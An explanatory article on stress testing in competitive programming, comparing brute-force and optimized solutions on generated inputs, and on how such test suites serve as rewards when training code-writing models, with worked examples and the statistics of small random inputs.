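# Stress testing against brute-force solutions in programming contests and in rewards for code-writing models

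## How contest programs are judged, and how the same tests became a reward

In competitive programming, a stress test is a loop that runs two programs on many generated inputs and stops when their outputs differ. One is a brute-force solution, which tries all possibilities or follows the problem's definition directly, and is slow but easy to get right. The other is the program the contestant means to submit, optimized to run fast enough on the largest input the problem allows. Researchers who train language models to write code have adopted this comparison. They need a very large number of test cases because a model's reward during training depends on whether its program passes them.

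### A problem, its tests and its verdicts

Programming contests began in the 1970s. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical contest, in which individuals or teams get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem statement gives the task, the input and output formats, the largest permitted input, a time limit, and one or more sample tests, which are example inputs with their correct outputs. Contestants send their source code to a server, called the judge, which compiles it and runs it on hidden tests.

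Backspace, a medium-difficulty problem from the contest site Codeforces, shows what contest problems are like. It gives two strings, s and t, and asks whether a typist can end up with t by going through s one character at a time, either typing each character or pressing Backspace in its place. Backspace deletes the last remaining character, if there is one. The typist can turn "ababa" into "ba" by pressing Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters, but cannot turn it into "bb". A single input can hold up to 100,000 such questions, with strings that total up to 200,000 characters, and the program has two seconds to answer them all. The one sample in the problem statement has four questions, and its longest string has six letters.

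A brute-force solution to Backspace tries every way of typing the string that the problem statement allows. The typist either types each character or presses Backspace instead, so a string of n characters can be typed in 2ⁿ ways. That is about a million ways for 20 letters, and for 200,000 letters the number of ways has more than 60,000 digits. The optimized solution reads both strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves one letter back in each string. If they differ, it discards two letters of s, the one that Backspace replaced and the one that Backspace deleted. This takes roughly n steps, but it takes an argument to show that the method is correct, and it is easy to make a mistake at the start of the string, where a Backspace may have nothing to delete.

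A brute-force solution that compares every item with every other takes about n² steps. At n = 200,000, that is 40 billion steps, which take 40 seconds on a machine that performs a billion simple steps a second. A solution that takes n steps finishes in a fifth of a millisecond on the same machine.

The judge answers each submission with a short verdict. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), written for the International Collegiate Programming Contest, define the usual ones:

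- Accepted: the submission is correct.
- Wrong Answer: the program produced incorrect output, or output in the wrong format.
- Time Limit Exceeded: the program ran too long on at least one test.
- Runtime Error: the program crashed, for instance because it divided by zero or ran out of memory.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, accepts a program only if its output is correct on every test. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) guarantees that every hidden test respects the limits in the problem statement, so contestants don't have to handle inputs outside those limits.

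This is hard on contestants because they learn little from a rejection. Under the *contest rules* of the 2025 Universal Cup finals, teams get neither a partial score nor the number of the test they failed. A team that gets "Wrong Answer" knows that its program fails on some input, but not what that input looks like. The samples seldom help because there are so few of them. Training problems in CodeContests, the dataset that Li and colleagues assembled, have two on average.

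Incorrect guesses are also penalized. ICPC adds 20 penalty minutes for each incorrect submission to a problem that the team later solves, and uses penalty minutes to rank teams that have solved the same number of problems. In an early version of its rules, Codeforces deducted 50 points for each extra attempt, so a 1,000-point problem solved after ten minutes earned 960 points on the first try and 860 on the third. During the contest, the site ran only a preliminary set of tests, usually two to ten, which typically left out the largest inputs and the corner cases. It ran the full set after the contest, and some programs that had passed the preliminary tests then failed. The practical reason for stress testing is to find failing inputs before submitting and so avoid these losses.

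### Checking one program with another

Test inputs are easy to produce, but it is harder to know the right output for each one. Whatever supplies that output is called an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. An oracle can be a person working out the answer by hand or another program. In a simple example from the newsletter Computer Things, a programmer who has written a new, fast multiplication routine can multiply two random numbers with it, multiply them again in the ordinary way, and compare the results.

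In 1981, Davis and Weyuker started from the common practice of running a program on some test cases and considering it correct if the outputs are right. This requires someone who can tell whether the outputs are right, but for some programs nobody can, because people wrote them to find answers that nobody had. As Barr and colleagues recount, the proposed remedy was a "pseudo-oracle", a second version of the program that a different team might write, perhaps in a different programming language. The tester runs both versions on the same input and accepts the result if they agree. The second version has to be independent of the first because two programs that share a mistake can agree on a wrong answer.

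The large-scale, automated form of the idea came from compiler testing at the computer company DIGITAL. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, fed the same machine-generated C programs to several compilers and looked for cases where one gave a different result, crashed or ran forever. The main argument for this method was that it saved people time. Working out the expected result of a test by hand is slow, but a computer can compare millions of results and leave people to examine only the few that differ. Much of the effort went into the inputs. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's outermost layer, so McKeeman built generators that produced increasingly valid and realistic C. Even the cruder inputs exposed problems, such as a compiler that could not handle too many leading zeros in a hexadecimal number.

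A contestant's stress test is differential testing in which one program is trusted more than the other. McKeeman compared compilers on an equal footing, so when two disagreed, somebody had to work out which was at fault, if either was. In a contest, the brute-force solution is usually so simple that the contestant suspects the optimized one first. However, the brute-force solution is fast enough only for small inputs.

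Three smaller programs are often used alongside the pair. A generator produces the test inputs, usually at random from a seed, a starting number that lets the programmer recreate the same input later. In the Codeforces "hacking" feature, which let contestants attack one another's programs with their own inputs, a submitted generator had to produce the same test every time. A validator checks whether an input obeys the limits in the problem statement, because failing on an illegal input doesn't show that a program is wrong. A checker decides whether an output is right when the problem allows several, for example a set of numbers in any order. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, built a dataset of 26,600 contest problems and found that 25.4% of them needed more than a plain text comparison.

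### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the training system assigns the answer a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Contest problems suit this well because the judge's verdict converts directly into a reward and nobody has to read the program. The usual coding reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *RefineRL* (2026) describes this rule as standard, and He and colleagues trained with exactly this rule.

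Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trace the use of unit tests as a training signal from CodeRL in 2022 to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. AlphaCode, also from 2022 and sometimes included in this history, used tests mainly after training. Li and colleagues had the trained model write an enormous number of programs for each problem, discarded the roughly 99% that failed the sample tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

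Under the all-or-nothing rule, a program that fails one test out of a hundred gets the same reward as one that fails them all, so some researchers give partial credit. Let |T| be the number of tests and k the number that a program passes before its first failure. *RefineRL* compares the standard reward with k/|T| and (k/|T|)², and adopts the square because it gives little reward for the early tests and more for the later ones. *X-Coder* (2026) gives −2 if the code does not compile, 0 if it compiles but passes no tests, and otherwise five times the share of tests passed. The paper's stated reason is that training converges faster this way.

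Suppose a program fails only the seventh of ten tests. The standard reward is 0. The linear and squared versions in *RefineRL* stop counting at the first failure, so they give 0.6 and 0.36. The *X-Coder* rule counts all nine passes and gives 4.5 out of 5. All four rewards are calculated from the same ten results, so if the expected output of the seventh test is wrong, all four are too low.

### Why dataset builders make their own tests

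Contest sites already have good tests, but He and colleagues found that for most problems the human-written tests are proprietary and impossible to collect from the web. AtCoder was one exception, where they could use official tests that had been made public earlier. Codeforces shows its hidden tests after a contest ends but, as Li and colleagues point out, it does not show in full any test longer than about 400 characters. Inputs for Backspace can run to 200,000 characters, so the tests that would fail a slow program are cut off.

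The official judge's verdicts are as close to the truth as anyone can get, and He and colleagues submitted programs to it to measure how accurate their own tests were. But it is far too slow to provide rewards during training, which involves running hundreds of programs for every problem.

This leaves the builder of a dataset roughly where the contestant was, with a statement, a couple of samples and no hidden tests. The builder may also have accepted solutions, which are human submissions that passed the official judge. About 68% of the problems that He and colleagues collected came with at least one correct program that could serve as an oracle. For the others, the expected outputs have to come from another source, and a brute-force solution is an obvious candidate. A contestant needs one input on which the programs disagree, and then fixes the bug. A dataset builder instead stores the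 inputs with the oracle's outputs and uses them to grade every program the model writes, so a wrong output can cause repeated grading errors.

Such tests can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong or too slow program that passes, typically because no test exposes its flaw. Li and colleagues call it a slow positive if its outputs are correct and it is only too slow. A false negative is a correct program that fails, perhaps because the oracle gave a wrong output, the input violated the limits in the problem statement, or the checker rejected a valid alternative answer.

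Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 20 correct and 80 wrong, and the tests pass 18 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, 12 out of 80, or 15%. The false negative rate is the share of correct programs that fail, 2 out of 20, or 10%. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, 18 out of 30, or 60%. Precision depends on the model as well as the tests. If only 5 of the 100 programs were correct and both error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to 24%.

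Published figures do not always follow these definitions. Li and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 40% in the example rather than 15%. McKeeman uses "false positive" for a case in which two programs give different results and both are correct.

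## The stress-testing loop, step by step

After a "Wrong Answer", a contestant needs one input on which the program fails, preferably short enough to work through by hand. Contestants search for it like this:

1. Write a brute-force solution.
2. Write a generator that takes a seed and prints a small random input.
3. Run both solutions on the input from seed 1, then seed 2 and so on, comparing the outputs each time.
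4. Stop at the first difference and print the input and both outputs.
5. Find the bug, fix it and start the loop again.

In China the method is called 对拍 (duipai), according to a commenter on a Codeforces post by efimovpaul where contestants compare how they stress test.

### A bug in the largest-sum problem

Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of a non-empty run of consecutive numbers in a list. For [3, −4, 5, 1] the answer is 6, from the last two numbers. ZhangShan (2026), in *[Tool] stress.ojcloud.net*, uses this problem to demonstrate a free online stress tester, with a bug that many contestants have written at some point. In Python, the two solutions and the generator might look like this:

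```python
import random

def brute(a):
    sums = []
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i, len(a)):
            sums.append(sum(a[i:j+1]))
    return max(sums)

def optimized(a):
    best = 0          # the bug
    run = 0
    for x in a:
        run = max(x, run + x)
        best = max(best, run)
    return best

def generate(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    n = rng.randint(1, 5)
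    return [rng.randint(-5, 5) for _ in range(n)]
```

The brute-force solution follows the definition, adding up every run of consecutive numbers and returning the largest total. A list of five numbers has only 15 runs. ZhangShan's version extends each sum by one number at a time instead of starting over, which saves a lot of time on long lists but hardly any on lists this short.

The optimized solution goes through the list once. The variable `run` holds the largest sum of any run that ends at the current number. That run is either the current number alone or the best run ending one place earlier plus the current number, so the program takes the larger of the two sums. On [3, −4, 5, 1], `run` takes the values 3, −1, 5 and 6, and `best` ends at 6.

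The program wrongly starts `best` at 0, as if the problem allowed an empty run. On the input [−2], `run` becomes −2, `best` stays at 0, and the program prints 0 instead of −2. It always prints the larger of 0 and the right answer, so it fails only when the right answer is negative. That happens exactly when every number is negative, because a zero or a positive number is by itself a run with a sum of at least 0. A sample with even one positive number therefore will not reveal the bug.

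The loop itself is short:

```python
for seed in range(1, 1001):
    a = generate(seed)
    expected, got = brute(a), optimized(a)
    if expected != got:
        print(seed, a, expected, got)
        break
```

ZhangShan's generator produced lists of one to eight numbers between −10 and 10. The loop stopped within a few tests at [−3, −5], where the optimized solution printed 0 and the brute-force solution printed −3. If the generator had produced only positive numbers, the loop would have found no difference.

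To fix the bug, the contestant starts `best` at the first number of the list, or at a value lower than any possible sum, and runs the loop again from seed 1. This repeats the input that failed, and later seeds, which the first run stopped before reaching, may expose another bug. ZhangShan's corrected program passed all 200 tests, the tool's default number.

Stopping at the first difference saves a good deal of work. In *How should I do stress testing of my solution during a contest?*, leafvillageninja (2020) describes debugging without this step, which took about an hour. The contestant generated more than 300 test cases in one file, ran both solutions on it, pasted the two outputs into a website that highlights differences, and then searched the input file for the case that produced the difference.

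### Seeds and repeatable inputs

Mistakes with seeds are easy to overlook because the loop still runs and reports results as usual. ZhangShan mentions an unseeded generator that prints the same input every time, so a thousand tests check only one input.

Seeding the generator from the clock can be nearly as bad. ADJA's tutorial on stress testing originally used the current time in seconds as the seed. A commenter pointed out that every run within the same second then gets the same input, which allows at most 60 different tests a minute, however fast the programs are. The commenter's own script uses the loop counter as the seed, and ADJA updated the tutorial.

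The same commenter warned about expressions like `2 + rand() % 999`, which produces numbers from 2 to 1,000 and is easy to get wrong by one. A small function that takes the lower and upper limits avoids the arithmetic.

Saving every input makes repeatable seeds less important. Gonzalez Rosales does this in a script that tests a binary search for the first position of a number in a sorted list. The buggy program returns whichever matching position it reaches first. The generator has no fixed seed, so each run tests different lists. One run found the bug at test 11 and another at test 7, but both times the failing list was saved in a file.

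Problem setters need more than this, because several people may have to produce the same tests on different computers. Many use testlib, a C++ library for writing generators, validators and checkers. *Generators with testlib.h* (xuanquang1999, 2019), a translation of a guide to the library, gives the basic rule that the same command must produce the same test with any compiler on any platform. C++'s own random functions break this rule because their results can differ between compilers. A testlib generator computes its seed from its command-line arguments, so `g 100` always gives the same test and `g 100 0` gives a different one.

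A seed recreates an input only while the generator stays the same. If the contestant raises the maximum length from 5 to 8, seed 37 may produce a different list, so it is safer to keep the failing input along with its seed.

### Shrinking a failing input

The simplest way to get a short failing input is to generate short inputs. The USACO Guide's *basic debugging* page, part of a training site for the USA Computing Olympiad, says small cases are usually enough. A contestant can start the loop with lists of one number and raise the maximum length by one only after a few hundred tests have found no failure.

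Sometimes a bug appears only on longer inputs, and then the contestant may be left, in ZhangShan's description, squinting at 2,000 random numbers. The way to shorten such an input is to remove a piece, run both solutions again, and keep the shorter version if the outputs still differ. With a long list it is faster to try removing half of it at first, then quarters, and single numbers only at the end. After that, the contestant can move the remaining values toward zero. Starting from ZhangShan's failing input, this takes three attempts:

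| Input | Brute-force solution | Optimized solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, −5] | −3 | 0 | Starting point |
| [−3] | −3 | 0 | Still fails, keep |
| [−1] | −1 | 0 | Still fails, keep |
| [0] | 0 | 0 | Agrees, go back to [−1] |

The last two rows nearly give the bug away, since the program is right for 0 and wrong just below it.

Each shortened input must still be valid under the problem statement. Removing the only remaining number would leave an empty list, which has no non-empty run, so a failure on it would not be evidence of a bug. If the input begins with the length of the list, the length has to change as well. A validator can check automatically that each input is valid. If the program has two bugs, shrinking may also switch from one to the other, because the procedure only checks whether the outputs still differ. This does little harm to a contestant, who has to fix both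 bugs anyway.

### One file or separate programs

The Python script above keeps everything in one file, which efimovpaul also prefers because it is quick to set up. However, the contestant has to remove the test code before submitting. efimovpaul avoids this by adding the test code to a copy of the file and fixing the bug in the original. Other contestants wrap the test code in a compiler switch so that it runs on their own computer but not on the judge's.

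Two solutions in a single file can interfere with each other. If both use a global array called `a`, one may read values the other left there. The USACO Guide recommends putting each C++ solution in its own namespace, which keeps identical names apart. Both solutions also have to be in the same language.

The alternative is three separate programs and a script that connects them. On Linux, the script can be this short:

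```bash
for ((seed = 1; ; seed++)); do
  ./generator $seed > input.txt        || break
  ./brute < input.txt > expected.txt   || break
  ./optimized < input.txt > actual.txt || break
  cmp expected.txt actual.txt          || break
done
echo "stopped at seed $seed"
cat input.txt
```

This tests the program that the contestant will submit, including the parts that read the input and print the output. The brute-force solution can be in Python and the optimized one in C++. In the script, `|| break` stops the loop if a program crashes. Without it, if both programs crashed before printing anything, the script would compare two empty files and count them as a match. A time limit for each run prevents a program stuck in an endless loop from stalling the whole test. ZhangShan's tool allows two seconds by default.

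When the programs are separate, a contestant who fixes the optimized solution but forgets to recompile it will test the old version and see the same failure. Compiling inside the loop prevents this but wastes time on every test. The Windows version of ADJA's script compiled inside the loop until a commenter noticed.

### Replacing one data structure

Writing a whole second solution is not always necessary. Suppose the numbers in the largest-sum problem could change, and the answer was needed again after each change. A fast solution could use a segment tree, which divides the list into blocks, each made of two smaller ones. For each block it stores four values: the total, and the largest sums of a run that starts at the left edge, a run that ends at the right edge, and a run anywhere in the block. The best run in a block lies in its left half or its right half, or crosses the middle. If it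 crosses the middle, its sum is that of the left half's best run ending at the right edge plus that of the right half's best run starting at the left edge. After a change, the program updates only the blocks that contain the changed number.

It is easy to make small errors in a segment tree. To check for them, the contestant can make a second version of the program that replaces the tree with an ordinary list and recalculates the answer from scratch after every change, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. This takes a few minutes, and if the two versions disagree, the error is almost certainly in the tree. However, because the versions share everything else, comparing them cannot reveal that the contestant has misread the problem.

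### Comparing outputs when several are right

For a problem with one right answer, comparing text is nearly enough, except that outputs may differ in spaces and line breaks, which most judges treat leniently. Gonzalez Rosales sets the comparison program, `diff`, to ignore all white space, which also makes it treat "1 2" and "12" as equal. Splitting each output into words and comparing them one by one is safer. Decimal numbers need a small tolerance, because two correct methods may round differently.

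Text comparison fails if the problem allows several correct answers. Suppose the largest-sum problem asked for the start and end of the run instead of its sum. In [2, −2, 2], the first number, the last number and the whole list all have the sum 2, so the two solutions may print different positions and both be right. A checker then has to read the positions in each output, check that they are within the list and in the right order, add up the numbers from start to end, and compare the two sums.

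If the optimized solution's sum is smaller than the brute-force solution's, the optimized solution is wrong. If it is larger, the brute-force solution has missed a better run, or the checker has a bug. The *polygon codeforces tutorial*, written for problem setters, recommends reading both answers with the same function, because a checker that trusted the reference answer might reject a better one without anybody noticing. A tester of many Codeforces contests, nor, gives setters the same advice and warns them against adding conditions that are not in the problem statement. For example, if a problem asks for a connected graph, a checker should not reject two edges between the same pair of points unless the statement forbids them.

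### The cost during a contest

Stress testing takes time that a contestant could spend on the next problem. BochanRealID (2026), in *Stress testing, proofs, and CF round 1100 (Div. 1+2)*, reports spending 15 to 20 minutes on a brute-force solution after a rejected submission. Later in the same contest, BochanRealID wrote a solution to a problem with several valid answers and saw that its outputs differed from the samples. Scoring both outputs by hand would have shown whether they were equally good, but BochanRealID instead wrote a brute-force solution that tried every order of n items and, for each order, every choice of which items to skip. There are n! × 2ⁿ such combinations, about 46,000 for six items and 3.7 billion for ten. The brute-force solution crashed, and BochanRealID gave up and submitted the original program, which was correct, about half an hour after finishing it.

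Stress testing gets faster with practice. The builder of a stress-testing site, commenting on efimovpaul's post, needs five to ten minutes of coding per problem and considers anything over fifteen not worth it. Fifteen minutes seems a sensible limit for an ICPC contestant who has not yet submitted, since a rejected attempt adds 20 penalty minutes. After a rejection, there is more reason to test, because guessing at the bug can lead to several more penalties.

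Some problems have no practical brute-force solution. Noobish_Monk mentions problems about matrices, where there are too many possibilities to try them all. There are about 34 million five-by-five grids of zeros and ones, and about 69 billion six-by-six grids.

### How problem setters use the loop

A bug in the setter's main program, called the model solution, can spoil a contest for every contestant, because that program produces the expected output for every test. The *polygon codeforces tutorial* therefore runs a stress test before it creates any official tests. Polygon is the system in which setters prepare problems for Codeforces. On its stress test page, the setter chooses a generator and several solutions, and Polygon compares the solutions' outputs with those of the model solution.

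The tutorial's example problem is to determine whether a list of numbers can be reduced to all zeros by repeatedly subtracting 1 from each of the first k numbers or each of the last k, choosing any k each time. The model solution does this in one pass. The brute-force solution tries every possible subtraction and records the lists it has already reached. The author adds the brute-force solution to Polygon under the label "Time limit exceeded" because it gives correct answers but takes too long on large inputs.

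The generator makes one to ten lists at a time, with 20 numbers in total and values from 1 to 5. Polygon repeats the command until the time runs out, adding a random string to it on each run. Testlib computes the seed from the whole command, so the extra string changes the input. If the outputs differ, Polygon shows the command, which the setter can use to recreate the failing test. In the example the outputs agreed, but these small tests could not have revealed an error that depends on large values, and the real problem allows 30,000 numbers with values up to a million. The tutorial's conclusion that the model solution contains no bug therefore goes too far.

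Setters also write solutions that they know to be wrong. *What is Polygon*, the system's own description, mentions model solutions that are "correct and wittingly incorrect". The setter wants the outputs of the incorrect ones to differ from those of the correct solution. For the largest-sum problem, a setter could upload the program that starts at 0 and label it "Wrong answer". If it passed every official test, the tests must lack a list of only negative numbers. A stress test against the correct solution would then find one to add.

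The Polish Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students, was already working this way when *A Proposal for a Task Preparation Process* (Diks, Kubica and colleagues, 2008) described its rules. An analyst writes the model solution from scratch, even if the problem's author has supplied one. The analyst also writes slower solutions and wrong ones of the kinds that pupils are likely to submit, and a table records which solution should pass which test. During a later check, the organizers write another program to validate the inputs and an independent solution, which need not be fast, to confirm the outputs. They run the model and incorrect solutions on all the tests, and also look for slow programs that score too well.

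When inputs are small, a setter can test every possible one instead of choosing at random. One recommendation, from nor, is to include every possible test within some small limits, along with large random tests and tests aimed at particular wrong ideas. For the largest-sum problem, there are 780 lists of one to four numbers with values from −2 to 2. In 30 of them every number is negative, so testing all 780 is certain to catch the program that starts at 0.

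## What small random inputs catch and what they miss

When the two programs disagree on a valid input, at least one of them usually has a bug. Agreement on 1,000 inputs in a row is harder to interpret, because its significance depends on how often the generator produces an input that would expose a bug.

### How much a clean run shows

Let p be the probability that one random input exposes the bug. The input misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The loop therefore finds the bug within N tests with probability

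1 − (1 − p)^N

and the first failure comes after 1/p tests on average. If one input in a thousand exposes the bug, 1,000 tests find it with a probability of 63%, and 3,000 tests with a probability of 95%.

The same formula limits p after a clean run. If p were 3/N, N tests in a row would come up clean about e⁻³, or 5%, of the time. So after N clean tests, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean tests put p below 0.3%, and the 200 tests that ZhangShan's tool runs by default put it below 1.5%.

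*An introduction to QuickCheck by example* shows how a few hundred clean tests can still mislead. QuickCheck is a Haskell library that checks a claim on random inputs. The tested claim was that no two whole numbers multiply to 10, which 2 and 5 disprove. Three runs of 100 tests passed, and the fourth failed at its twelfth test. By the rule of three, the 300 clean tests only meant that fewer than about 1% of the random pairs were counterexamples.

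The limit on p holds only for the generator that produced the tests. The program that starts `best` at 0 can pass a million tests with only positive numbers. The conclusion that p is below 3 in a million is then correct, because p is zero for that generator, but the judge's tests may well include a list of negative numbers. The tests also have to be independent, so 500 repeats of the same input count as one test.

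### Why short lists expose the largest-sum bug

The program that starts at 0 fails exactly when every number in the list is negative. If the generator draws each number from −3 to 3, three of the seven possible values are negative, so a list of n numbers exposes the bug with probability (3/7)ⁿ.

| Length of list | Probability of exposing the bug | Average number of tests to the first failure |
|---|---|---|
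| 1 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 7.9% | 13 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 69 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4,800 |
| 20 | 0.000004% | 23 million |

If the generator picks each length from 1 to 5 with equal probability, p is the average of the five probabilities, about 14.8%. The first failure comes after about 7 tests on average, and 30 tests have a 99% chance of finding the bug. With lists of 20 numbers, p is about 4 in 100 million, and a loop that runs 1,000 tests a second would need more than six hours on average to find the bug.

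Picking the length first also matters. Of the 19,607 lists of one to five numbers in this range, 16,807 have five numbers. A generator that chose evenly among the lists would nearly always produce a long one, and p would drop to 1.9%.

The best list length depends on the bug. This bug appears only when every number is negative, so each extra number makes a failure less likely. A program that failed whenever two neighbouring numbers were equal would never fail on a list of one number, but it would fail on 46% of lists of five and 95% of lists of 20. Testing lists of varied lengths catches both kinds of bug.

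### The small scope hypothesis

Contestants rely on small inputs because experience suggests that most bugs show up on them. In software testing this is called the small scope hypothesis. It holds that testing every input up to some small size limit, the "scope", will find a high proportion of errors. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, trace the hypothesis to a 1996 paper by Jackson and Damon.

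Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, tested the hypothesis in 2003 on ten Java programs for data structures such as lists, heaps and search trees. They made between 205 and 297 altered copies of each program by changing an operator, a variable or a method call, for example "<" to "<=". They then ran the original and the copies on every valid input up to a certain size and compared the outputs, which amounts to a stress test with the original program as the oracle. These are the results for a binary search tree, which keeps smaller values to the left of each node and larger ones to the right:

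| Most nodes in the tree | Number of inputs | Altered copies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 26.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 69.9% |
| 3 | 90 | 79.8% |
| 4 | 408 | 92.6% |
| 5 | 1,880 | 98.5% |
| 6 | 8,772 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 41,300 | 99.3% |

Inputs of at most five or seven elements caught more than 90% of the copies for eight of the ten programs, and almost 90% for the other two. No input could catch a copy whose change makes no difference to what the program does. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the uncaught copies from the two lowest-scoring programs. For one program, all the copies they inspected were equivalent to the original. The other program was too complicated for them to be certain, but inputs one size larger caught none of its remaining copies.

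One of the altered search trees has a bug that appears only when the tree is large enough. To delete a node with two children, the program walks down a chain in the left part of the tree. The altered copy goes back to the start of the chain at every step, which is harmless if the walk has at most one step but makes the copy loop forever if it has two. The paper puts the smallest failing tree at five nodes, but in the code it prints, a two-step walk needs six: the deleted node, its right child and a chain of four on the left. Trees of five nodes already run every line of the program, so tests can run every line without revealing the bug.

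This is good evidence about small mistakes in short programs, but the values in the search trees went no higher than seven, so the experiment provides no evidence about bugs that appear only with large numbers or long running times.

What counts as small also differs greatly between problems. Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 problems in answer-set programming, where a program consists of logical rules that a solution must satisfy. They measured an input's size by the number of different constants in it. For a graph-colouring problem, 20 tiny inputs caught 95% of the altered programs. For a labyrinth puzzle, inputs caught 7% at size seven and 94% at size eight. For a knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit every square of a board and return to its start, they caught 0% at size five and 77% at size six, probably because no such tour exists on a five-by-five board,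 so both the original and the altered programs correctly find no solution.

Testers would like to know in advance what input size they can stop at. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* sketches how to calculate such a size for some formulas in Alloy, a language for describing software designs. If no counterexample exists up to that size, none exists at all. Oetsch and colleagues proved that there is no general method for calculating this size, even for a simple class of logic programs.

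The approach has also worked on a program much larger than a contest solution. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Coppit, Yang and colleagues tested Galileo, which NASA used to estimate how likely complex systems are to fail. Their oracle, Nova, was a second program that followed the formal specification directly, without the optimizations, so it was almost useless for large inputs. They ran more than 250,000 small inputs and found faults in Galileo, Nova and the specification. When outputs differed, experts worked out the right answer by hand, which was feasible because the inputs were so small.

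### Listing every small input

Testing every small input, as nor recommends to problem setters, removes the element of chance. There are 7³ = 343 lists of three numbers from −3 to 3. A loop over all of them is certain to find a bug that only one list exposes, while 343 random draws have a 63% chance of finding it, because some lists come up several times and others never. For Backspace, there are 126 strings of one to six letters using only "a" and "b", or 15,876 pairs of strings. A brute-force solution tries at most 64 ways of typing for each pair, so the whole test takes about a second even in a slow language.

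*ANN: SmallCheck 0.1* (Runciman, 2006) announced a Haskell library that works this way. SmallCheck tests every value up to some depth, a measure of how many steps it takes to build the value, and then raises the depth. Runciman based it on programmers' folklore that a program which fails at all almost always fails in a simple case. Runciman later added in another announcement that a program which passes every simple case almost never fails. Because SmallCheck tests small values first, the first failing input it finds is already small and needs little shrinking.

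Testing every input quickly becomes impractical because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. There are 16,807 lists of five numbers from −3 to 3, 5.8 million lists of eight and 282 million lists of ten. In *Why not use smallcheck?*, a 2026 discussion among Haskell programmers, one participant describes a record with six fields and about five values for each. There are 15,625 such records, but a test that takes two of them needs 244 million pairs. The same participant wrote a sorting function that crashed only on lists of 18 or more numbers. SmallCheck ran about 65,000 tests in ten minutes without getting close to that length. Since 2023, SmallCheck's developers have described the library as largely obsolete and recommended random generators that shrink failing inputs.

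Random sampling from slightly larger inputs seems to work about as well as testing every small input. Marinov and colleagues compared all inputs up to one size with an equally large random sample from inputs up to the next size. The random sample caught the same number of altered copies for three programs. It caught fewer for five programs, by at most one percentage point, and more for two, by two and five points. They concluded that testing every input can be more effective. For a contestant, though, the better choice is usually whichever method is quicker to write.

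### Integer overflow

A program can be correct on every small number and fail on large ones because a computer stores numbers in a limited space. The usual integer type in C++ holds values up to 2,147,483,647, and on most machines a larger result wraps around to a negative number.

Suppose the numbers in the largest-sum problem can be as large as a billion. The contestant has fixed the starting value of `best` but stores sums in 32-bit signed integers. On the list [1,000,000,000, 1,000,000,000, 1,000,000,000], the sum of the first two numbers fits, but adding the third gives −1,294,967,296 instead of 3 billion, so the program prints 2 billion. Lists of five numbers from −3 to 3 cannot expose this overflow because their sums stay between −15 and 15.

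The list is short, so the contestant only needs a second generator that makes short lists of very large numbers. But if the brute-force solution uses the same integer type as the optimized solution, it also computes the sum of the whole list as −1,294,967,296, takes 2 billion as the largest sum, and agrees with the optimized solution. The brute-force solution should therefore use a wider type, or Python, whose integers grow as needed.

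Other overflows do need long inputs. Suppose the task is to count the pairs of equal numbers in a list. A list of n equal numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which first exceeds the limit at n = 65,537. A contestant can find such an overflow by running the optimized solution alone on a large input, without waiting for a brute-force solution. The widely used C++ compilers GCC and Clang have an option that reports an overflow when it happens, so the contestant doesn't need to know the expected output.

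### Code that runs only on large inputs

Some optimized solutions contain code that small inputs never reach. Suppose a program splits a list of 200,000 numbers into blocks of 450 and stores the total of each block, so that it can add up a long range in a few hundred steps. A test list of ten numbers fits in the first block, so the code that combines blocks never runs and the stress test can't detect mistakes in it. The same applies to programs that switch to a different algorithm above a certain size.

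A contestant can often deal with this by shrinking a constant in the program. With blocks of two numbers, a list of ten has five blocks, and a random range often covers several of them. The contestant then restores the original block size before submitting.

This also works for problems that ask for the remainder of a huge count after division by 1,000,000,007. On small inputs the count may never get that high, so a program that omits the remainder step still passes. If both programs use 7 instead, the mistake shows up almost at once. Programs that also divide modulo the prime need a prime larger than any number they divide by, so 101 may be safer than 7.

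Sometimes the bug is a constant that is too small. To find a distant ancestor of a node in a tree, many programs store jumps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. With 17 such jumps, a program can climb 131,071 steps, which is too few for a chain of 200,000 nodes. The contestant may have taken the base-2 logarithm of 200,000, which is 17.6, and rounded it down instead of up. If the program calculates the number of jumps from the size limit, setting the limit to 5 reproduces the mistake. The program then stores only the jumps of 1 and 2, which together climb three steps, but climbing a chain of five nodes can take four.

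### Slow algorithms

Comparing outputs on small inputs cannot show that a program is too slow. A solution that takes n² steps finishes in 25 steps on a list of five numbers, and its answers are right. Slowness is a common reason for rejection. He et al. found that 14.9% of the incorrect programs written by people, and 30.0% of those written by three language models, had failed by exceeding the time limit.

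A large random input may also fail to expose a slow solution. He et al. give the example of summing the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A slow solution walks from each node to the root, one edge at a time. A generator that attaches each new node to a random earlier one makes shallow trees. With 200,000 nodes, the average distance to the root is about 12 edges, so the slow solution takes 2.4 million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes 20 billion steps, or 20 seconds at a billion steps a second.

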